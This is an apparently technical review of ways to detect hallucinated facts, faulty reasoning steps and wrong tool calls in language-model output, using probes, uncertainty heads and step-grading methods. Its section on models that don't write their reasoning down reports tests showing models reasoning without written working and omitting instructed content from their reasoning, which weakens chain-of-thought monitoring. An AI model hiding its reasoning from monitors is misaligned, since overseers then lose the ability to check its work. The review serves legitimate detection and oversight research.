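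The comparison with resampling is less conclusive than the gap between 0.90 and 0.71 suggests. To compute semantic entropy for an entity, the researchers who tested the probes kept all the text before it and sampled ten short continuations. If a model has already called Rory Byrne an architect, every continuation builds on that mistake. Fan and colleagues instead sampled whole new answers and counted how many supported each claim, reaching 0.73 on LongFact and 0.85 on biographies. Nobody has compared that method with these probes on the same text, although a probe certainly takes much less computation.

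The probes also had an advantage because they, unlike the other scores, were trained on labels. To see how much this mattered, Obeso and colleagues asked the models whether sentences from their own answers contained a false statement. On long answers the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training on labelled sentences raised it only slightly. Labels alone therefore don't seem to explain the probes' lead, though a better prompt might have made the trained models more accurate.

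The results also don't show how often a probe would highlight the ordinary words between entities, because the probes in the test scored entities that Claude had already picked out. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, address this with two probes on Gemma-3-12B. The first finds entities that contain a checkable claim, and the second uses the hidden states across each entity to estimate the probability that it is false. They found that splitting the task into these two steps was critical for reliable detection.

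### Errors in the training labels

The labels come from a language model, and Obeso and colleagues audited them in two ways. A person checked 50 entities by web search and agreed with 84% of the labels. In a larger test, a model rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors. The labelling model found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false.

These two kinds of mistake affect the results differently. The labeller gave the right label to every inserted error that it picked out as an entity. It never picked out the others, so they are absent from the test rather than counted as true entities. True entities that it wrongly marked as false stay in the test. In a report with 60 false and 140 true entities, the labeller would mark 48 of the false ones and 22 of the true ones as false. If those 22 were a random selection, even a perfect detector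 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84, below the 0.90 of the probe with adapters. The limit depends on how common errors are, and it would be 0.92 if half the entities were false.

One explanation is that the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers than in the audit. The other is that the probe has learned a pattern in the labeller's mistakes, since the same labeller produced the training and test labels. This is plausible because Claude was instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to mark them as impossible to verify if it was unsure, and those entities then counted as false. A probe trained on such labels would learn to flag obscure details even when they are true. A second set of labels from Claude Opus 4 for 224 answers changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two Claude models may make similar mistakes.

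Labels for short answers are easier to produce, because each trivia question has one known answer, but they are a poor substitute for labels on long answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on trivia questions scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on trivia by less than 0.05. This may be because a trivia question determines which words are the answer, while an entity in a long text also depends on everything the model has written before it.

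Labelled long answers from a different model are a better substitute. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, and its scores differed by at most 0.02.

### Side effects of adapters

A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but adapters alter its hidden states and therefore the text it writes. Obeso and colleagues used two tests to measure how much the adapters degraded Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original model's, with a score of 50% meaning equal quality, and they ran both models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

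| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | Preferred to the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no constraint | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, light constraint | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, penalty for changed probabilities | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Most of the results above use the light constraint, which adds a little ordinary next-token training. Writing with those adapters switched on would make a model's answers noticeably worse. The penalty in the last row acts on any difference between the adapted and the original model's token probabilities. It removes the damage and lowers AUROC by 0.004, so there is little reason to use the other versions while a model is writing. Alternatively, the original model can write the text, with the adapters used only to read the finished text, which takes one more pass through the model.

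Some of the changes were welcome. For example, with one set of lightly constrained adapters, Llama-3.3-70B still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it could not confirm the name. Obeso and colleagues give only a few such examples and don't measure how often this happens.

### Uncertainty heads

Entities are convenient for training, but a reader usually wants a score for a whole claim. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called an uncertainty head, that gives one score per claim. Its inputs are the model's token probabilities and attention weights rather than its hidden states. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes a token's hidden state. Every layer has several sets of these weights, called attention heads, which are different from the uncertainty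 head.

The method works as follows:

1. For each token, collect the attention weights to the few tokens before it, from all attention heads in all layers. Add the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
2. Compress these numbers into a shorter vector, and add a marker that shows whether the token belongs to the claim.
3. Process the vectors of all tokens in the answer with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.
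4. Average the results over the claim's tokens, and convert the average into a probability that the claim is false.

The markers let words shared by two claims contribute differently to each claim's score. For example, the claim that Halden Pumps bought Tolne Valves and the claim that it did so in 2011 both depend on the words "bought", "Tolne" and "Valves" in the report, but the network processes the answer separately for each claim.

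GPT-4o split the training answers into claims and labelled them from its own knowledge, which cost about $100 for 3,300 biography questions. Shelmanov and colleagues then tested the uncertainty head on biographies and on seven subjects not in the training data. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) for Mistral 7B. The hidden-state probe is SAPLMA, an earlier method that Shelmanov and colleagues trained on the same biographies.

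| Subject | Random order | Claim-conditioned probability | Hidden-state probe | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
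| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Most of the drop in PR-AUC from 0.66 on biographies to 0.40 on books may reflect how rare errors were, rather than a failure to generalize. Only 11% of the claims about books were unsupported, so 0.40 is 3.6 times what a random order would score, compared with 2.3 times for biographies. The uncertainty head's lead over claim-conditioned probability was also about as large on the new subjects (0.10 to 0.23) as on biographies (0.16). Training on the other subjects as well raised the score by at most 0.02. Even so, a PR-AUC below 0.5 means that a reader who checked the flagged claims would mostly be checking true ones.

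All eight subjects involve encyclopedic answers about well-known things, so they are more like one another than like a company report. The method did carry over to other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, an uncertainty head trained on English biographies had a PR-AUC of 0.54 on Chinese biographies and 0.44 on German ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.31 for claim-conditioned probability.

Shelmanov and colleagues also trained versions of their network on different inputs. On held-out biographies, the network reached 0.64 with attention weights and token probabilities, 0.58 with hidden states alone, and 0.59 with all three. The versions with hidden states began to memorize the training examples after one to three rounds of training, perhaps because hidden states contain so much information about the subject of the text. Obeso and colleagues had good results with hidden states, but their linear probe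 has far fewer parameters than a transformer, and they trained it on more varied questions.

Researchers only partly understand why attention weights should reveal false words. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait and answered "falcon", although he holds gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 gave high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid this drop. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that when a model makes something up, it relies more on general expectations about the topic and less on the immediately preceding words.

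Their own method needs no labels and gives one score for a whole answer. It also deals with the problem that later words look certain once the model has committed to a mistake. If $P_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $a_i$ its attention weight to the token before, the confidence in token $i$ is

$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_i \, c_{i-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take the invented founder Erik Lindqvist, with a confidence of 0.30 for "Erik" and a probability of 0.95 for "Lindqvist". If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the confidence in "Lindqvist" is only 0.60, because part of the doubt about the first name carries over.

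### Whose knowledge does a probe read?

Obeso and colleagues tested whether probes detect uncertainty specific to the model that wrote the text. They ran each of their five models' answers through the other four and used a probe on the reading model to score the text. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. If the probes detected uncertainty specific to the writing model, the gap would be much larger. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and errors by larger models were harder for every probe to detect.

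In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) report that another model's hidden states can show which words are false better than those of the model that wrote them. They labelled each token as the first token of a false span, a later token of one, or neither. They then trained five classifiers to predict these labels from the outputs of ten components in a model's layers. Three of the classifiers end in a layer that scores the whole sequence of labels and discourages impossible sequences, such as one where a false span continues without having started.

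In most of their comparisons, the reading model was more capable than the writer, so a better result could simply reflect greater knowledge. For example, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters found the first tokens of false spans in text by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 with a PR-AUC of 0.47, compared with at most 0.38 for SmolLM2 itself. The important test was therefore the reverse, in which SmolLM2 read answers by the much larger Mistral 7B. These are the PR-AUCs for the first tokens:

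| Classifier | Mistral 7B reads its own text | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with sequence layer | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT, a pretrained network, with sequence layer | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random order | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The best result for the smaller reader is 0.021 higher than the best for the writer. This is weak evidence that the smaller reader is better, because the test text contained only 57 first tokens, the results come from a single training run, and the writer did better with two of the five classifiers. Changing the layers can make a larger difference than this. When Gupta and Buscaldi replaced their selected layers in SmolLM2 with randomly chosen ones, its PR-AUC on its own text rose from 0.330 to 0.380 with the simplest classifier.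 The study does support the weaker claim that a small outside reader can do about as well as the writer, which agrees with the small losses in the larger experiment by Obeso and colleagues.

Probes may detect suspicious text rather than the doubt of the model that wrote it. The labels make this more plausible, since they may have taught the probes to distrust obscure details. Transfer between models is consistent with this explanation, but it could also occur because models learn from similar data and tend to lack the same facts, so a model reading the text may be uncertain at the same words as the model that wrote it.

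Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this explanation with short questions. Before a model answered a question, their probes used hidden states to predict whether the answer would be right. On complete test sets, a probe on another model of similar size usually predicted this about as well as a probe on the answering model. However, the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on the other model would have looked accurate even if it detected only that model's own ignorance.

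When Ashuach and colleagues counted only the questions on which the two models differed, the answering model's own hidden states had an advantage. In tests that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on two of the three sets of factual questions, and smaller or less consistent on the third. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage on mathematics problems. Models therefore seem to have some private information about their factual knowledge, but it is a small part of what a probe can use.

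Much of the rest probably comes from the reading model's own knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, after training for the task, predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct more accurately than Llama3-70B did. The paper attributes this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which would also explain why Obeso and colleagues' probes worked better on larger models. If probes responded only to how the text looks, the reading model's knowledge should matter less. No experiment on long answers has yet separated the effects of knowledge and appearance, for example by testing probes on obscure truths and on falsehoods that look ordinary.

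Because the writing model's internal uncertainty matters so little, someone who receives a report from a commercial model can have an open-weight model read the finished text and use a probe on that model to score it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this design to check answers against the passages an agent has retrieved. The reading model receives the passages, the question and the answer in a single pass and generates no text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also uses a linear probe on an outside reader to find statements that a source does not support. This design suits the claims in the Halden Pumps report that the agent copied from tool results, because the reading model can check them against the evidence it receives. For claims from memory, an open-weight reader may know less than the commercial model that wrote them, and the weaker results on text by larger models suggest that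 it would miss more errors.

### False relations between real things

Entity labels can miss errors like the one about William Waldegrave's grandfather, where both names are real and only the relation between them is false. Obeso and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their approach.

Their labels cover some of these errors anyway. Half of the labelled spans had five tokens or fewer, and 90% had at most 13, but the longest were whole phrases. One was a claim that the US Senate had never ratified something because of opposition from Senator Henry Jackson. Both the Senate and the senator are real, so the claim's truth depends on the relation between them. The labeller tended to mark longer phrases when it could not assign an error to one name or number.

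Obeso and colleagues found similar accuracy for people, dates, organizations and other types of entity, but they do not report accuracy separately for false relations, so it is unknown how well the probes find them. The true recall for false relations could be well below the average, because measured recall leaves out errors that the labeller never marked. A score for the whole claim, such as that of an uncertainty head, at least has a label that covers the relation, but Shelmanov and colleagues did not test false relations separately either.

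### Confident falsehoods

A model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace may answer "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, because his name and that city often appear together in its training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject of the question. If so, it should be easy for a probe to detect an invented birthplace for an unknown person but hard for it to detect the Chicago error.

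To test the idea, Cheang and colleagues had two open-weight models complete 12,293 short factual sentences. To divide the wrong answers into two groups, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. An error counted as driven by an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For Llama-3-8B, this applied to 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16%. They then trained and tested probes on each group of errors together with correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs.

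| Score | Llama-3-8B, driven by association | Llama-3-8B, other errors | Mistral 7B, driven by association | Mistral 7B, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Token probabilities were no better than guessing at detecting errors driven by association, and the probe was only moderately better. This is partly because the group includes only errors in which the subject's name matters as much as it does in correct answers, so we should expect some similarity in the hidden states. It is still a practical problem, because a probe in use has to handle both kinds of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture, the AUROC for the easier errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

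Ashuach and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that probes could still predict a substantial part of the models' success on factual questions when the questions were reduced to their names and nouns. The probes evidently relied a good deal on how familiar the subject was to the model, and familiarity cannot reveal a false statement about a familiar subject.

Other studies confirm that confident errors are common. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave false answers despite having the right knowledge, 9% to 43% of those answers were highly certain, depending on the model, prompt and certainty measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models repeat the same confident errors in different settings, and that existing countermeasures do little to prevent them. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty heads cannot help if a model has learned misinformation in training.

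These experiments used short answers, so the share of confident falsehoods in long reports is unknown, though it probably depends on the subject. Llama-3-8B answered 95% of questions about the least-known subjects incorrectly, but only about 1% of those errors were driven by association. For the best-known subjects, 48% of its answers were wrong, and 29% of those errors were driven by association. A report on a famous company may therefore contain fewer errors than one on Halden Pumps, but a larger share of them would be the kind that probes tend to miss.

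## How are single reasoning steps and tool calls scored?

Measurements taken inside a model often indicate that a chain of reasoning will end in a wrong answer, but they have rarely shown which step caused the error. The results for tool calls look better. In one large test, simple probes separated wrong calls from right ones with AUROCs above 0.80 for most of the models, although the probes may have done this partly by recognizing difficult kinds of task. No score for a call can show whether the tool will return correct data, because the model writes the call before any data arrives.

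### From tokens to a step score

Messages and tool calls in an agent's run have a clear beginning and end, but the steps within its reasoning don't. A model may write thousands of tokens of calculation, doubt and correction before it acts, so researchers have to choose a rule for dividing them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at every blank line and merges neighbouring blocks until each step has at least 400 tokens. This rule is easy to automate, but it can put a mistake and its correction in the same step. Shorter steps would locate an error more precisely, but there would be more steps to label and fewer tokens to base each score on.

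Next, a pooling rule turns the token scores of a step into one number. Suppose a step has 400 tokens. The average token probability is 0.60 over the 20 tokens where the model works out the debt of Halden Pumps, and 0.95 over the rest. A second, harmless step averages 0.93 throughout. Both steps end with a full stop that has a probability of 0.99.

| Pooling rule | Step with the doubtful calculation | Harmless step |
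|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Lowest mean in any 20 neighbouring tokens | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Last token | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only the lowest window separates the two. The last token's probability is nearly useless here, but probes often use its hidden state because attention lets the model draw on the whole step when computing it.

Combining step scores into one score for the whole chain of reasoning requires the same choice of rule. Oh and colleagues list methods that use the average, the least confident part or the end. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares such rules for a probe that predicts whether the final answer is correct. The AUROC was 0.83 for the mean over all steps, 0.80 for the maximum, 0.79 for the first step alone and 0.75 for the last. The interval for the maximum rule's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.88, so the order of the rules could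 be due to chance.

The paper takes the first-step result as a sign that the model's hidden states indicate early on whether the reasoning will succeed. A simpler explanation is that they reflect how hard the question is. A hard question makes a wrong answer more likely even if the first step is correct, so a score that mostly measures difficulty doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

### TokUR

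Token entropy mixes missing knowledge with harmless variety in wording. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, try to separate the two by disturbing the model slightly and observing how much its predictions change:

1. Add small random changes to the weights in the attention layers. Repeat this to get $M$ slightly different versions of the model.
2. Have every version compute its probabilities at each token of the answer that the original model wrote.
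3. Average the probabilities over the versions and compute the entropy. This is the total uncertainty at that token.
4. Compute the entropy for each version separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric part, and whatever remains of the total is the epistemic part.
5. Add up the values over all tokens of the answer.

With $P_m$ for the probabilities from version $m$ and $H$ for entropy, the epistemic uncertainty at one token is

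$$H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} P_m\Bigr) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(P_m).$$

Suppose one version gives "2011" a probability of 0.9 and "2012" a probability of 0.1, and a second version gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The averaged probabilities are 0.5 each, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each version alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both versions gave each year 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but the epistemic part would be 0 because their probabilities would be identical.

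The tests used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and scored whole solutions, not single steps. These are the AUROCs for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH500) and a harder mixed set (DeepScaleR). DeepConf and Self-Certainty are earlier scores based on token probabilities.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
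| TokUR, epistemic | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DeepConf | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

TokUR leads clearly on the two harder sets, and DeepConf is slightly better on the easy one. Asking the model whether its solution was right ranked solutions worse than chance. TokUR's success does not seem to come from separating uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because the aleatoric part, which should not reflect missing knowledge, detected errors as well as the epistemic part did.

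Step 5 suggests that TokUR also succeeds because it adds up uncertainty over all tokens. This penalizes long solutions, as the product rule does, and long solutions are wrong more often.

### Length and the U-Lens

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, measured how far length can explain this success. They used answers from three open-weight reasoning models to four sets of questions, including olympiad mathematics and trivia. To control for length, they sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results.

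| Score | Usual AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Counting an answer's tokens worked almost as well as TokUR, which needs five extra passes through the model. Among answers of similar length, TokUR did worse than mean token entropy, which needs no extra passes. Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust can still use length, but it is much less useful for comparing steps that a rule has cut to similar lengths.

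The U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own method, needs no labelled errors. It starts from words that express doubt or certainty, in four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, the method computes the direction in the hidden states that makes words of doubt more likely later on and words of certainty less likely. It then measures how closely a token's hidden state aligns with those directions. To score a whole chain of reasoning, it takes this measurement at the end-of-reasoning marker and multiplies it by the mean token entropy.

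Taking the same measurement at every token gives a map of the reasoning. When Qwen3.5 answered the question "Was Hamlet left-handed, and did he love Ophelia?", the map showed missing information where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and conflicting evidence where the answer set Hamlet's love against his cruelty. Such a map could in principle point a reader to a doubtful step, but Braun and colleagues measured accuracy only for the score of the whole chain and illustrated the map with examples. In this form, the map also shows the mix of categories at each token, not the amount of uncertainty.

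Braun and colleagues also added one of the directions to the hidden states during reasoning, which made the model hesitate even on simple questions. This shows that the directions influence what the model writes, but not that they are strongest where it makes mistakes, since a model can hesitate over a correct step and write a wrong one without hesitating.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to grade steps directly. In the original approach, people mark each step in a large set of solutions as right or wrong, and a language model learns to predict the marks from the question and the solution so far. Developers use the grades to choose between solutions or to reward good reasoning during training. To score a whole solution, early work multiplied the grades of all its steps or took the lowest one, according to Oh and colleagues.

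A process reward model is separate from the model that wrote the solution, so it can grade the steps without that model's token probabilities or hidden states. This means it can grade a commercial model's work as long as the reasoning is visible. However, it requires labelled steps and running an extra model, and that model must be good enough to recognize the mistakes.

Subhnil and colleagues point out that human marks measure whether each step is valid by itself, not whether it ruins the answer. Suppose an agent divides Halden Pumps' revenue of €310 million by 4,200 employees and writes €7,400 per employee, then corrects this to about €74,000 two steps later. A good grader marks the division as wrong, even though the final answer is right. The agent could also choose a method that can't work for this problem and carry out every step correctly. In that case, the choice of method has already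 ruined the answer, although no calculation is false.

A step can also be scored without human marks, by measuring how often the model still succeeds from that point. Researchers stop the solution after step $t$, let the model finish it several times, and record the share of correct answers, $V_t$. This requires problems with known answers. The score applies only to the model tested, since a stronger one might recover where a weaker one fails. A continuation also counts as a success if it reaches the right answer by a bad argument.

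### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil and colleagues used these shares to define the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. A single low share is not enough, because a few unlucky continuations can produce it. They therefore took the highest share at the current step or any later one,

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'},$$

and chose the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or lower. Here is an invented solution with eight continuations from each point, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning:

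| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct continuations | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Highest share from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No continuation succeeded after step 2, but a quarter did after step 3, so the solution was still recoverable and the fatal step is step 4. If the highest share of successful continuations is already 0.1 or lower at step 0, the problem is too hard for the model. If it never falls that low, the solution is a near miss, and another attempt at the ending would often have been right.

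Subhnil and colleagues applied this to wrong solutions of hard mathematics problems by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retracted something, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe therefore scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher, less than the 0.05 they had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

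Subhnil and colleagues found that a linear classifier underestimates how much the text reveals. This bears on the claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the signs of error are hidden from anyone who reads only the text, because the evidence for that claim is a comparison between a probe and a simple linear classifier of the words in the first step.

The probe was worst at detecting fatal steps, the errors that matter most for locating a fault. With a cutoff of 0.5, it rated 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions with a fatal step as probably correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. This may be because the text after a fatal step follows smoothly from it. But a second probe, trained on the shares of correct continuations, used the same hidden states and ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the errors a probe misses depend partly on how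 researchers train it.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained probes to locate the fatal step in a finished solution, counting a guess as correct if it was within two steps. Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so they compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step at the same relative position. For the smaller model, the probe never beat the rule in ten training runs, tested on 2,289 solutions. The average of five probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the fatal step is. For the larger model, they tested only one kind of probe, which did worse than the rule.

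Better probes may exist. The target was noisy because it came from 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, and the software often read the hidden states from slightly too early in the text. But these results don't justify highlighting one step as the cause of an error.

Continuing the solution from several points works better. A search by this method tried an average of 6.6 points per solution and came within two steps of the fatal step in 80% of cases. The 80% overstates the method's accuracy, because the search used the same continuations that defined the fatal step. The method also requires a problem with a known answer and, with at least four continuations per point, must finish each solution more than 25 times on average.

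### When models don't write their reasoning down

A reasoning step can be scored only if the model writes it down, and the strongest models can do more and more without written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured this in late 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives figures for mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models in the tests had solved only those that take about 6 minutes.

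Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves when pretraining makes models better at predicting text, and after some design changes. Developers pursue better prediction for other reasons.

If a model calculates Halden Pumps' revenue per employee without writing out the division, a process reward model can't grade that step, and the token probabilities cover only the result. Only the hidden states would still contain information about the calculation.

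Written reasoning can also be incomplete. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, the test doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

### The parts of a tool call

Tool calls have to be written out, because outside software must read them. They are also short, and parts of them follow fixed rules. Suppose that the agent needs Halden Pumps' accounts for 2024 but writes

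`get_accounts(company="Halden Pumps", date="2023-12-31")`

The call has four kinds of parts, and the model is nearly certain of almost all of them. The probabilities are invented.

| Part | Text | Tokens | Probability of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | get_accounts | 3 | 0.99 |
| Argument names | company, date | 2 | 0.99 |
| Brackets, quotation marks and other signs | ( = " , ) | 10 | 0.999 |
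| Value of the first argument | Halden Pumps | 2 | 0.98 |
| Value of the second argument: year | 2023 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Value of the second argument: month and day | -12-31 | 2 | 0.99 |

The mean over all 20 tokens is 0.97. It would have been 0.99 if the model had given the year a probability of 0.95, so the doubt about the year barely lowers the mean. With another 80 tokens of near-certain syntax, the mean for the doubtful call would also be 0.99.

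Three other rules still reflect the uncertainty about the year. The first takes the lowest token probability, which is 0.45. The second multiplies all the token probabilities, which gives 0.40, compared with 0.84 if the year had been at 0.95. The third multiplies the probabilities within each argument, which gives 0.96 for the company and 0.44 for the date. The third rule is the most informative because it shows a reader or a program which argument to check.

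Ordinary software can find some errors in a tool call without any score. It can reject a call that names a tool that doesn't exist, omits a required argument, or gives a number where the tool expects text. But it can't detect a wrong date, such as 31 December 2023, if the date is valid.

### Probes on tool calls

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states reveal such errors. It ran 18 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 750 tasks each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. A program classified each response as one of seven outcomes. The table gives the share of responses with each outcome for two of the models, with examples from the search for Halden Pumps' accounts.

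| Outcome | Example | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The accounts for 2024 | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| Incorrect value | 2023 instead of 2024 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong type | A number where the tool expects text | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Syntax error | A missing bracket | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Unnecessary call | A search when none is needed | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented tool or argument name | "get_debts", which doesn't exist | 0.4% | 0.4% |
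| Missing argument | No company name | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For both models, the most common error was an incorrect value, which ordinary checks tend to miss.

Yeats and colleagues recorded the hidden state of each call's last token at every fifth layer. They excluded the models that made too many errors, which left 14 of the 18. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 70% of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

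For most models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it was highest at the middle to late layers. The average AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. Among the nine smaller models, the accuracy of a model's tool calls was almost unrelated to how well the probe worked, so the larger models' higher accuracy probably doesn't fully explain their higher AUROCs.

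The false alarms would be a burden in practice. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct ones for the largest models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong. At the 34% rate, the probe catches 90 of the wrong calls but also flags 306 correct ones, so fewer than one in four warnings is justified.

The figures for single models are also imprecise. Llama-3.3-70B made only about 24 errors in the 225 tasks kept for testing, so its AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction.

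Another problem is that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B made errors in 42% of the Java tasks and 24% of the JavaScript tasks, but in only about 4% of the Python tasks. A score based only on the programming language, with Java rated most doubtful and Python least, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on this model's calls. The hidden states almost certainly encode the language, so much of the probes' performance could come from detecting a difficult kind of task. If so, an agent that works only in Python would benefit much less from them. Yeats and colleagues don't report AUROCs within a single language.

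The same doubt applies to the study's most promising result. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on one set of error types and tested them on another. One set contained incorrect values, missing arguments and syntax errors, and the other contained unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models in both directions, and higher for the larger ones. They conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general. Such probes would be valuable because nobody can collect examples of every error in advance. But if both sets of errors are concentrated in the Java tasks, a probe that had only learned to flag Java tasks would transfer equally well.

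Training a model for tool use seemed to make the probes less effective. Among the smaller models, AUROCs were about 0.05 lower for those with this training. The gap was wider between two models with the same base, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, which was trained for tool use. However, Llama got only 53% of its calls right, and nearly four fifths of its errors were wrong types, which may be easier to detect than the subtler errors of a better model.

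An earlier study, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), used hidden states from more of the tool call: the start of the tool name, the average over the argument tokens, and the closing bracket. Including the arguments should help detect an error in one of them, although averaging can dilute the signal from a single wrong value, just as it does with probabilities. The study used only the final layer, which is probably not the best choice given later results for middle layers.

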